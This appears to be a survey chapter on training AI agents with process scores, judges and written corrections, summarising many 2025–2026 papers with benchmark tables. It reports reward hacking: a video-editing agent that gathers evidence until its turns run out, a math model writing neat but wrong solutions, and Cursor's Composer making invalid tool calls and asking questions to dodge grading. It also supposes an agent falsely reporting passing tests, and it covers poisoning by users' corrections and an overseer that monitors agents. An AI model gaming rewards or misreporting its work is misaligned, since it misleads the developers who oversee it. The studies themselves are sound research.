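
| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Tests alone | Tests and rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% |
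| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% |

The rubric added 2.7 points for the small model and 2.4 for the larger one, or about 13 and 12 tasks out of 500. Chance could explain much of either gain, although the fact that both models improved is some evidence of a real effect. Training on tests alone made the small model worse, so more than half of its gain only makes up for that loss.

Agents trained with the rubric also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. Some reduction is to be expected, because one of the criteria rewards staying within a step budget.

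The comparison doesn't show which criteria helped. Since the rubric can name the files and functions to change, a failing agent that looked in the right place gets more credit than one that never found it. GPT-5 solved more tasks when Kim and colleagues' harness notified it that it had opened a relevant file, so information about location helps by itself. The gain from the rubric may come mostly from this information and only a little from rewarding careful habits. The experiment also didn't separately measure how the agents worked, for example by their share of Lucky Passes. It is therefore evidence that process scores can help an agent pass more tests, but not that they improve how it works.

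The same project supervised the process in two other ways, and both produced gains. Before reinforcement learning, the models learned by imitating successful runs by stronger models. For one version of these runs, a teacher model proposed several actions at every step, and a checker that knew the hidden tests and the location of the repair picked the most useful one. Imitating these runs instead of ordinary successful ones raised the small model's score from 33.6% to 37.8% and the larger model's from 56.4% to 59.2%.

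The researchers also used the trained judge while the agent was working, to rate several candidate actions before the agent carried one out. This raised the larger model's score from 63.5% to 71.2% and the small one's from 38.9% to 40.7%, but the larger model's average time per issue rose from 22 to 37 minutes. The larger model gained about three times as many points this way as it had when the judge supplied a reward during training. However, rating actions takes extra computation on every new issue, while supplying a reward takes it only during training.

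### Scoring each step of a data analysis

DataPRM, the judge in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, scores every step of an agent that analyses data by writing and running code.

DataPRM can run code of its own before it gives a verdict, because many mistakes in data analysis produce no error message. In one case, an agent wrote code to draw a 5.5 km risk zone around proposed roads on a map of deforestation. The code ran and the agent reported success, but the map had no such zone. A judge that only read the code and its output accepted the step.

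Existing judges were also too harsh on mistakes that an agent could correct. An agent that opens an unfamiliar data file may guess the name of a column, get an error and then look up the correct name. Judges trained on mathematics tended to treat the wrong guess as fatal, even in runs that ended with the right answer. DataPRM gives 1 to a correct step, 0 to a mistake that the agent can't recover from, and 0.5 to a correctable mistake that produces useful feedback.

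DataPRM was better than the alternatives at choosing among attempts. On DABStep, a benchmark of data-analysis questions, the answer it chose from 16 attempts was right 40.9% of the time, compared with 38.0% for a majority vote. A version that could run code but didn't use the middle score reached 39.8%. A judge for mathematics with 18 times as many parameters reached 29.1%, slightly lower than when it chose from eight attempts.

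For reinforcement learning, the reward was half the result and half the average step score:

$$R = 0.5\,y + 0.5\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here $y$ is the result, $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. If the judge's score for the last step differs from the result, the result replaces it. When the result is either 1 or 0, this correction ensures that every passing run scores higher than every failing one. A passing run gets at least $0.5 + 0.5/T$, even if all its other steps score 0, while a failing run gets at most $0.5 - 0.5/T$. With ten steps, these limits are 0.55 and 0.45. With 100 steps, the gap between them is only 0.01, so a long failing run with high step scores can earn almost as much as a long passing run with low ones.

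Averaging also gives up some of the detail that the judge provides, because GRPO still gives every step of a run the same credit.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct this way, with four runs per question. It scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two benchmarks of questions about data tables. On both, it outperformed a copy trained on results alone. The outcome grade also came from a language model, which judged whether the answers were right.

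The training curves, which track entropy (a measure of how varied the model's choices are), suggest a reason for the improvement. When the model trained on results alone, its entropy had fallen to about 0.12 after 200 training steps, and its reward stopped rising. With process scores, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. If every choice were between two tokens, an entropy of 0.12 would mean that the model picked the less likely one about 2.6% of the time, and 0.18 would mean about 4.4%. An agent that hardly varies its approach produces four similar runs, which probably all pass or all fail. Step scores can still separate such runs and give the agent something to learn from.

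The rising reward is weak evidence on its own, because half of it comes from the judge. But the share of questions that the agent answered correctly at least once in three attempts also rose with process scores and not with results alone, so the agent was apparently finding solutions it had previously missed. The experiment doesn't show whether a method that uses less compute to keep the agent's choices varied would have the same effect.

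### When the process score rises and results fall

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained an agent to edit film trailers and ran into a serious failure. The agent works much like a coding agent. It has a command line and a set of media tools, can take up to 100 turns, and has to leave its result in a file. The four types of task were choosing the shots for part of a trailer, putting shots in order, deciding where each shot starts and ends, and adding sound and transitions. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on 716 tasks and tested it on 81 tasks from films not used in training.

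As in *OpenClaw-RL*, a judge scored each turn using the earlier history and the tool output that followed. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave +1 for new and relevant information, a verified correction or a real improvement to the edit, 0 for routine work, and −1 for errors or pointless repetition. Each turn's score was the average of three verdicts. A different model or a fixed formula graded the finished edit. The judge saw the agent's actions but not its private reasoning. This is a sensible precaution because rewarding a model's written reasoning can make it less informative.

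The process score entered training as a second advantage, which could differ from turn to turn:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

$A_i^{\text{out}}$ compares the result of run $i$ with the results of the other runs in its group. $A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$ compares the judge's score for turn $t$ of run $i$ with its scores for turn $t$ in the other runs. Zhao and colleagues kept the weight $\lambda$ at 0.5 in one experiment and reduced it to zero partway through training in another.

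| Training | Average score, all tasks | Choosing shots | Sound and transitions | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.657 | 0.152 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Results alone | 0.413 | 0.821 | 0.201 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Results and process, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.482 | 0.239 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Results and process, decreasing weight | 0.447 | 0.804 | 0.293 | 100 | 6.2% |

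With the fixed weight, the agent inspected more images, wrote longer reasoning and called three times as many tools as the agent trained on results alone. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the scores for the finished edits began to fall after the 30th of 50 updates, because the agent often gathered evidence until it ran out of turns and never delivered a result. It did worse at choosing shots than before training, scoring 0.482, about what an agent would get by selecting every available clip without looking at any (0.478).

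This is reward hacking, even though each rewarded habit is good in moderation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these habits helped early in training and that the agent then overused them.

An invented example shows how the formula could encourage this. Suppose seven of eight runs inspect another clip at turn 30 and get +1, while the eighth writes its answer to a file and gets 0 for routine work. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so writing the answer gets a process advantage of about −2.5, or −1.2 after multiplying by $\lambda$. Training will then discourage the agent from writing its answer at that point unless the run's result is well above the group average. The reward in *SWE-TRACE* prevents an unfinished run from outscoring a passing one, but this formula scales the two advantages separately before adding them, so the process advantage can outweigh the result.

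The repair was to keep $\lambda$ at 0.5 for the first 20 updates and then reduce it according to

$$\lambda = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

where $u$ is the number of the update. The weight drops to 0.36 at update 21, to 0.06 at update 25, and to zero at update 30. For the remaining 20 updates, only results count. The agent kept much of its habit of inspecting the footage but usually finished in time, and it got the highest average score of the four.

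Zhao and colleagues chose these dates after seeing where the two curves separated under the fixed weight. Developers with a new kind of task would have to watch for the same separation, which requires a reliable measure of results. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The exception was the task of adding sound and transitions, where even the fixed weight beat training on results alone. Its runs were the longest, averaging 87 turns before training and 65 after training on results. They were also the most uneven. The judge rated 17% of the untrained agent's turns as good and 36% as bad, compared with 43–55% good and 9–12% bad on the other tasks. Training on results alone gives all of these turns the same credit, so step scores had more to correct. This is what the credit assignment argument predicts, and long coding runs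 may well have a similar mixture. However, a language model provided the entire grade for this task, so the result is less certain than one based on tests.

### How closely process scores track quality

The risk of such failures depends partly on how well a process score agrees with the quality of the result. *GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) measured this agreement without training any agents. Eight language models built prediction models from data tables, for example to predict which bank customers will leave, in about 7,000 runs on ten tasks.

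The process was graded by fixed checks rather than a language model, such as whether the agent had inspected the data for missing values and whether someone else could reproduce its submission. Before penalties, 55% of the reward depended on how well the agent's model predicted, 30% on the checks of its code and working method, and 15% on how complete its plan was. A serious violation, such as giving the model access to the answers it was supposed to predict, set the reward for that step to zero.

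Tsymbalov and colleagues then compared the rewards with the quality of the submitted models on hidden data. The average rank correlation within a task was 0.296, where 1 means both measures put the runs in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Without the parts of the reward that came from the final submission, the correlation was 0.176. If both measures were roughly normally distributed, the run with the higher reward would be the better of two runs about 60% of the time at a correlation of 0.296, and about 56% of the time at 0.176.

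When the researchers pooled the runs from all tasks, the correlation was slightly negative. This is less of a problem for GRPO, which only compares runs of the same task, but it would mislead a developer who collected training examples by taking the highest-scoring runs across many tasks.

The reward was also misleading about the best way to organize the work. One set of agents worked without named stages such as inspecting the data or validating a model. Another set moved between such stages in whatever order they chose.

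| Way of working | Average reward | Average quality on hidden data | Valid submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.647 | 0.527 | 69.2% |
| Named stages in any order | 0.600 | 0.754 | 96.9% |

The free agents had the highest reward and the lowest quality of the seven main ways of working. Their scorable models were nearly as good as the other group's (0.762 against 0.779), but many of their runs ended without a valid submission, which counted as zero. As with the video-editing agent, the process score did not measure whether the agent delivered anything.

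Tsymbalov and colleagues also told some agents to maximize the reward. In two versions, the reward rose by only 0.003 and 0.014, while quality fell by 0.050 and 0.039. When they told agents to care only about the reward and deliberately leave the task unsolved, both reward and quality fell. The checks were therefore hard to exploit on request. Training is a much tougher test, because the agent makes thousands of attempts and the algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score, even tricks the model could not have described.

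### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

If a process score is only loosely related to quality, developers can restrict it to cases where the results don't distinguish between attempts. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer. When a group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, the method uses ordinary GRPO without process scores. When every attempt is wrong, it uses step scores from a process reward model, and when every attempt is right, it does nothing.

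Groups where every attempt fails are common on hard problems. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in MATH. After one pass through the training problems with ordinary GRPO, the figure was still 39.9%.

For such a group, the method first adds up the judge's scores from each step to the end of the solution:

$$c_j = \sum_{k=j}^{S} r_k$$

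Here, $r_k$ is the score of step $k$ and $S$ is the number of steps. The method then subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group from each sum and divides by their standard deviation. Each step gets its own advantage, which depends on how good the solution looks from that step on.

Agrawal and colleagues compared this with several alternatives on six benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from their separate scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

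| What the model trained on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers alone | 24.8% |
| Step scores multiplied into one score per solution | 10.0% |
| The same score, used only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| Separate advantages for each step | 21.7% |
| The same advantages, used only when every attempt fails | 27.8% |

The restriction mattered much more than the scoring method. Without it, training with either kind of process score did worse than training on answers alone, and with it, both did better. Giving each step its own advantage added only about one point over using a single score per solution.

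The gains were modest. The full method added 3.0 points for the small model and 1.6 for a model with 7 billion parameters. About two thirds of the small model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The small model's advantage was only 1.2 points over Dr. GRPO, an improved version of GRPO that also trains on answers alone.

Training on the multiplied score alone produced a clear case of reward hacking. The judge's scores rose quickly while the share of right answers barely changed. The solutions kept a neat step-by-step format but contained basic errors. To check whether the reasoning had improved in some way that the answers didn't show, Agrawal and colleagues had a second judge score solutions to the hardest problems:

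| Training | Score from the judge used in training | Score from a second judge | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied step scores alone | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| Step advantages, used only when every attempt fails | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The first model had learned to produce work that its own judge scored highly, but the other judge did not score it highly. A second judge can help developers detect this problem when they have no tests to compare with. Its scores are weaker evidence that the other model reasons better, since both models still got nearly all of these problems wrong.

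Adding up step scores favours long solutions if the scores are never negative, a weakness that could matter more for agents than for mathematics. Ten mediocre steps scored 0.5 each give the first step a sum of 5, while four excellent steps scored 0.9 each give it only 3.6. Jia and colleagues' warning about adding up success probabilities applies here too. A coding agent could raise its sum by reading a few more files, which is similar to what the video-editing agent learned to do.

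Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages stay the same if a trick raises all the sums in a group by the same amount. The proof doesn't cover a writing style that raises every step score by 0.1, because that would raise the sum by 1.0 at a step with nine more after it but by only 0.1 at the last step. Agrawal and colleagues also say the method still needs testing on code generation and tool use.

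### Which signal wins a disagreement

The designs use different judges and score different things, but their results differ most clearly depending on how they handle cases where process scores and test results disagree.

| Design | Judge | What it scores | When process and result disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-TRACE* | Model trained on pairs of runs, with a rubric for each issue | The finished run | A passing run always gets the higher reward |
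| *Rewarding the Scientific Process* | Small model that can run code | Each step, then averaged | A passing run gets the higher reward, sometimes only just |
| Zhao and colleagues, fixed weight | General language model, three verdicts per turn | Each turn | Either can win |
| Zhao and colleagues, decreasing weight | The same | Each turn | Either can win at first, and only the result counts later |
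| Agrawal and colleagues | Process reward model for mathematics | Each step and those after it | The result wins whenever the group has both right and wrong answers |

Of these five designs, only the fixed weight in video editing lowered average scores compared with training on results alone. It was also the only one that let the process outweigh the result throughout training. Shum and colleagues' combination of tests with a judge's score, which improved their coding agent, also scored passing runs higher than failing ones. The experiments used different models, judges and tasks, so the pattern is only suggestive. The comparison within mathematics is stronger evidence because the judge stayed the same and only the restriction changed.

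For coding agents, though, the restriction used in mathematics excludes the groups where process scores would help most. Agrawal and colleagues skip groups where every attempt succeeds because they regard those problems as solved. A group containing only runs A and B of the leap-day example would also be skipped, so the agent would not learn that diagnosing the fault is better than special-casing one date. *SWE-TRACE* does distinguish between such runs.

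It also gives the judge more influence as the agent improves, because more groups then contain only passing runs, and in those groups the judge's scores alone determine which runs training strengthens. Developers could reduce this influence by not dividing by the standard deviation. With $g = 0.7$, the advantages would then be 0.105, 0.015, −0.015 and −0.105 in the group of four passing runs, and 0.455, 0.245, −0.245 and −0.455 in the earlier group with two passes and two failures. The constant $g$ would limit the judge's influence in every group, but *SWE-TRACE* did not test this version.

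## Training on written corrections

In all of those experiments, the agent received the judge's opinion as a number. If an agent edits a file it never opened, a score of −1 can discourage the edit, but it doesn't include what the agent should have done instead, as a written correction such as "You should have checked the file first" does.

Language models can already use a written correction while it is in their context. Training on written corrections is meant to make the effect permanent. The developer adds the correction to the model's prompt, records how the model's probabilities change, and then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the correction. Researchers call this self-distillation because the teacher is the model with the correction in its prompt and the student is the same model without it.

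### From a reply to a change in the weights

*OpenClaw-RL*, by Wang and colleagues, does this while people are using the agent. After each action, the system passes the user's reply or the tool's result to a judge, which is also a language model. The judge scores the action +1 if the response shows that it worked, −1 if it failed or was unwanted, and 0 if the response is unclear. The system can run the judge several times and take the majority score.

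The judge also decides whether the reply contains something that would have helped the agent earlier. "Thanks, looks good" does not, so it only produces a vote. "You should have checked the file first" does, and the judge condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences. The system then adds the hint to the original prompt and has the teacher rescore the response that the agent already gave. For each token, it computes the gap

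$$\Delta = \log \pi(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{hint}) - \log \pi(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt})$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for that token, given everything earlier in the response. A positive gap means that the hint makes the token more likely.

The following invented example treats each possible next action as a single token. The system limits every gap to between −1 and +1, and then multiplies it by the student's own probability:

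| Next action | Without the hint | With the hint | Gap | Limited gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the file | 0.20 | 0.90 | +1.50 | +1 | +0.20 |
| Edit the file | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −1 | −0.50 |
| Run the tests | 0.30 | 0.05 | −1.79 | −1 | −0.30 |

A small update using the last column makes opening the file more likely and the other two actions less likely. A score of −1 for the edit would also make the edit less likely, but about two thirds of the probability it lost would go to running the tests, because that was already more likely than opening the file.

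The training loss combines the vote and the hint:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_{\text{vote}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{vote}} + w_{\text{hint}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}$$

Both weights are 1 by default, and the second term is zero when there is no hint. In live use, the agent gives only one response to each request, so GRPO has no group to average over, and the vote itself serves as the advantage.

The votes are biased because the judge is told to count every request for a change as a failure. If a user changes their mind, the agent gets −1 even if it did exactly what they first asked.

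### Ten sessions with simulated users

All the results on adapting to users in *OpenClaw-RL* come from simulated users. Qwen3-32B, a language model, played a student who wanted homework help that didn't look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The tasks were grade-school math problems. The first message in each session did not mention the preference, and the agent was counted as having adapted once its first response satisfied the user in three sessions in a row.

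The table shows the average number of sessions this took over five trials. Mem0 is a tool that stores notes about the user and adds them to later prompts, without changing the model's weights.

| Method | Three users sharing one model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Notes in memory (Mem0) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

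Hints alone were by far the slowest, which fits the earlier point that directive feedback is rarer than evaluative feedback. For a single user, the combined method was no faster than keeping notes, although notes take up space in every later prompt.

The choice of hint made a large difference. The judge writes three candidate hints, and the system normally picks the one whose teacher's plausible tokens overlap most with the student's. In a test with a larger model, this method took 12.5 sessions. Picking a hint at random took 16.1, slightly worse than using votes alone (15.8).

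The simulated users' preferences were about style and tone, not how the agent investigates or checks its work. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it improves how an agent codes.

Wang and colleagues ran a separate experiment without users. They trained agents for the command line, graphical interfaces, software repositories and tool calls, and tested whether step rewards help in two of these settings. Each turn's reward was the final result plus the judge's average vote on that turn, and they compared it with the rewards for the same turn number in other runs. The tool-calling agent scored 0.25 on competition mathematics with this reward and 0.19 when rewarded only for the final result. The graphical-interface agent scored 0.33 with step rewards and 0.31 without them, on tasks it had also trained on. For repositories and the command line, the researchers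 report only how accuracy changed during training, so the experiment doesn't show whether step rewards help coding agents.

### Error messages as corrections

Programs also produce written feedback for free. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher error messages and failed tests from programming-contest problems, along with a successful attempt from the same group if there was one. On the 131 such problems in LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. Training and evaluation used the same problems, with half of the tests held back, so the comparison with GRPO is fair but the score is weak evidence of performance on new problems.

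The gain could come from the text or from giving each token its own credit. To separate the two, the researchers averaged the teacher's token scores into a single number per attempt, which is as coarse as GRPO's. This version did worse than the full method but still beat GRPO, so the text helped even without per-token credit. Combining error messages with successful attempts also helped. In a shorter comparison, the model reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful attempts alone, and 48.3% with both.

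The method depends on the model being able to work out from an error message what it should have done. With the small, older Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method did worse than GRPO. Mixing in GRPO's advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt Qwen3-8B. This may partly explain why votes were so useful in *OpenClaw-RL*, where the agent had only 4 billion parameters.

### Replies from real users

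The best evidence on real user replies comes from ordinary chat. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses the user's next message as the hint, without a judge. If a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence, and complains, the teacher lowers the probability of the extra words but keeps the answer.

They trained four models on 14,000 logged conversations containing about 50,000 replies from real people. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmark measures. For example, its score rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 14.0% to 15.5% on a set of hard prompts that includes coding. The smaller Qwen3-4B got better at following instructions but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on the hard prompts.

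These conversations were filtered to favour users who corrected the model or expressed dissatisfaction. With a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B still improved at following instructions but fell slightly on the hard prompts, to 13.4%. Unrelated replies do little damage because they barely change the teacher's probabilities. When a user asked for an email and then asked for 27 × 4, the gaps were close to zero for the whole email. This protects the model from irrelevant messages, but not from relevant replies that are wrong.

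### Hints for long coding runs

Chat users react to a single answer, but a coding agent may go wrong at step 40 of a run that nobody watched. In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) therefore have a machine write the corrections. After a run fails its tests, the system writes one reminder for the whole run, based on the test results, and local reminders for moments when the agent ignored or misread a tool's output. The teacher receives each local reminder only when it rescores the next turn. Passing runs get no reminders, and the model learns to imitate them.

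The researchers first trained Qwen3.5-4B to imitate successful coding runs and then to follow reminders. At that point it solved an average of 41.6% of tasks across three repository benchmarks. Training with the reminders raised this to 47.9%, and the agent saw no reminders during the test. The earlier practice at following reminders mattered because the model can't learn from a reminder that its teacher ignores. This practice raised the share of reminders the model followed from 49.3% to 77.1%, and skipping it lowered the final average to 44.3%.

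Luo and colleagues also counted process errors, such as changing code without evidence or failing to check an edit, on 200 other tasks. The original model made 446 errors. It made 378 after learning to imitate successful runs and 222 after the full training. This is some of the most direct evidence that feedback on process can change how a coding agent works as well as how often it passes.

However, the error categories were the same ones the local reminders targeted, and a language model identified the less obvious errors. The main comparisons also don't include an agent given the same amount of further training on test results alone, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the reminders. The method trains the agent to imitate every passing run, so it would also teach the special case in run B of the leap-day example.

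### When a hint teaches nothing, or the wrong thing

A teacher that only rescores the student's own attempts has trouble introducing anything new. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, using mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. The teacher could solve some of them with a hint, but rescoring the student's attempts taught the student almost nothing. Training on solutions the teacher wrote worked much better.

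This is because the teacher comments only on situations the student reaches. If an agent never opens the leap-year helper, the teacher can't rescore what the agent would do there. The student has to learn the first part of a new behaviour before it can get feedback on the next part. In a test with invented facts, longer answers therefore took longer to learn.

Hao and colleagues propose a compromise in which the model finds the faulty stretch of a run, the teacher rewrites only that stretch, and the student trains on the rewritten part. This method beat the other distillation methods on simulated online shopping (52.4% against 46.8% for the next best) and scored highest on two sets of repository tasks. Choosing the stretch at random gave worse results, so the method depends on finding the mistake.

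Hints can also contain information that the agent won't have later. The hint "The fault is in the leap-year helper" would help the teacher fix this bug, but a student trained to match the teacher might learn to open that file without any evidence. *DemoPSD* (2026) calls this privileged information leakage. "Trace the error before you edit anything" is a safer hint because it applies to other bugs too. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, similarly concludes that complete solutions are the least useful hints and that a critique matched to the error can help. The judge in *OpenClaw-RL* had instructions not to reveal answers in its hints for mathematics and tool use.

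*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) reports a severe failure in which self-distillation on multi-turn agent tasks made the model's choices nearly random within 40 training steps, and its reward fell to zero. The paper attributes this to training that pushed the student towards targets it could not reach without the hidden information. The limit on the gaps in *OpenClaw-RL* guards against extreme updates of this kind. Without that limit, half of the tool-calling agent's responses eventually reached the maximum length, compared with a fifth with it.

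### What Cursor does with live reactions

The code-editor company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the model's interactions with users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens of interactions with it, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs its own benchmarks to check for regressions before releasing the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour.

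In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, but they come from real developers at work, while most of the results on learning from users depend on simulated people.

Composer also learned two ways to exploit its rewards. Cursor initially discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The survey and session logs showed that developers want agents to ask about ambiguous requests, but these questions let the model avoid being graded. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was editing less and less.

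Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch because real users complain when an agent stops being useful, but users can only complain about faults they notice.

Cursor added written feedback when training a later version, Composer 2.5. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, and continues with hundreds of valid calls. The one bad call hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder listing the available tools at the point of the mistake. For that turn only, it trains the model without the reminder (the student) towards the probabilities of the model with the reminder (the teacher). The reward for the whole run still applies. Cursor also used this method for coding style and communication, but gives no figures for how much it contributed. The hints are short and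 Cursor constructs them for particular mistakes. It doesn't describe using customers' own words as hints, though the live system does turn users' reactions into rewards.

### Mistaken corrections

Suppose a user tells the agent that 2100 is a leap year because it is divisible by 4. The agent's rule was right, but a teacher that accepts the correction will lower the probability of the correct code, and the student will learn the error. The risk is greater because the teacher is a language model, and language models often give in to confident users. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that a rebuttal sways a model more when it arrives as a follow-up message, and that casual feedback, even without justification, sways it more than a formal critique. Users' replies to coding agents are often casual follow-ups.

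Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest that the teacher's prompt could include principles for interpreting what users say. Wang and colleagues also warn that misleading corrections could poison the model, and call for stronger filtering. Luo and colleagues already filter machine-written hints, discarding any that are ambiguous, lack support in the record or reveal the reference solution.

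For coding tasks, developers could also rerun the task with the user's correction in the prompt and train on the correction only if more attempts pass the tests. This would catch the mistake about 2100 if the tests cover that year. It would be less useful for corrections about process, because an agent that follows good advice may pass no more often than one that ignores it.

### Learning to please

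The votes in *OpenClaw-RL* count a thank-you as success. If an agent falsely reports that all tests pass and the user thanks it, the false report gets +1. If the user discovers the problem an hour later and complains, the complaint counts against the agent's most recent action. So fewer dissatisfied messages could mean either that the agent works better or that it has become more convincing.

Researchers disagree about how much user feedback contributes to flattery by models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced flattery through the training of fully open models and concluded that it arises mainly in pre-training and when models learn to imitate example responses, before training on human preferences begins. That makes preference training a less likely origin, but continuous training on live user reactions is a different process and could still make flattery worse.

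Training on replies can also reduce flattery if users ask for less of it. In one of the personalization experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a simulated user disliked filler praise such as "Good question", and the model learned to leave it out. The experiment didn't test whether such training can teach an agent to contradict a user who is wrong, which is much harder than removing empty compliments.

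### One user's taste

A shared model also applies what it learns from one user to everyone else. In *OpenClaw-RL*, a model shared by three simulated users adapted faster than separate models did, but the users had compatible preferences and different tasks. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested conflicting preferences over time by having a simulated user switch to the opposite preference after 250 interactions, for example from short, casual answers to detailed, professional ones. The model soon reversed what it had learned. This is useful when one person changes their mind, but if two developers with opposite preferences share a model, it may drift towards the preferences of whoever has given more feedback lately.

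This problem is realistic for process feedback because developers differ widely in how closely they want to supervise agents. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, so fewer developers would have to agree. But these models might retain private information from their users, a risk Wang and colleagues raise for personalized training.

Developers can avoid both problems by storing corrections outside the weights. *TellOnce* (2026) turns a user's correction into a rule that applies only to the project where it came up, such as keeping comments that explain why a workaround exists. Across six models, agents met 31.6% of users' applicable preferences with no rules, 42.5% with Mem0's notes, and 54.0% with the relevant rules in the prompt. Compliance rose to 70.1% when the system converted the rules into checks that ran during the task, while the agents could still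 change their work.

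## Intervention experiments: advice given while the agent works

Anyone who steers an agent (advises it during a run) has to choose when to give advice and what to say. In run B of the leap-day example, a reminder to reproduce the error would be useful before the first guess, but much less useful after the special case has passed the test. If the adviser had found the fault, naming the leap-year helper would be more useful than the reminder.

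Kim and colleagues' harness used the answer key to notify GPT-5 when it had opened a relevant file. In more recent experiments, the advice usually comes from a second language model that has to rely on evidence from the run.

### Reviews at intervals and rules

The simplest way to trigger advice is to check on the agent at regular intervals. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own code, supervised by an overseer, a language model that reviews the run every 30 seconds by default and after key events. The overseer reads a condensed record of the run and judges whether the agent is making progress, looping or straying from its task. It can add a message to the agent's context or, after at least one warning, cancel the agent. In one example, it cancelled an agent that was looping while trying to install a program, and suggested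 that the parent agent start another with clearer instructions. The self-rewriting agent's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%, but the overseer was present from the start, so the rise doesn't measure the overseer's effect.

Frequent reviews are expensive, and they can produce advice that nobody needs. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, argue that a model asked both to diagnose a run and to give advice tends to find a problem even when there is none. Their system, LivePlan, leaves the diagnosis to fixed rules, which look for ten signs of trouble:

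| Type of trouble | Signs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped stage | Editing before locating the bug, finishing without a patch, or submitting without checking the patch | Block the action and give advice |
| Going in circles | Repeating the same reasoning or the same actions | Block the action and give advice |
| Stagnation | More than seven steps in a row spent on navigating, reproducing, editing or checking | Allow the action and add advice |
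| Repeated action | Returning to something the agent has already viewed | Allow the action and add advice |

When a rule fires, the agent gets a standard message. If at least five steps have passed since the last call to the adviser, a stronger language model, the adviser writes more specific advice instead. It recommends only the next step, because a wrong plan for the whole task can ruin a run. In another system, SAGE, an adviser once told the agent to change a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and finished without a patch, although it had solved the same task without advice.

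Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of advice on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark than SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the share of tasks that three agents solved:

| Advice | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| A new plan after a complete first run (SAGE) | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% |
| Standard messages, triggered by rules | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
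| Advice from a stronger model every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

LivePlan did better than advice given every five steps mainly because it turned fewer successes into failures. Across the three agents, it did this 11 times, compared with 44 for the regular advice. The two turned similar numbers of failures into successes, 92 for LivePlan and 99 for the regular advice. Some of these changes are due to chance, since an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. When the researchers kept only the tasks on which two unaided runs had given the same result, LivePlan's gains fell from 5–15 percentage points to 3–10. With Gemini, its lead over the regular advice shrank to half a point.

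In nearly all the runs that LivePlan spoiled, the advice was correct but the agent failed to carry it out. On one task, the adviser identified all five parts of the right fix, but MiniMax-M2.5 later decided that one of its own edits was wrong, undid it and submitted an incomplete patch. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend training agents to follow advice by rewarding them at each step for doing so.

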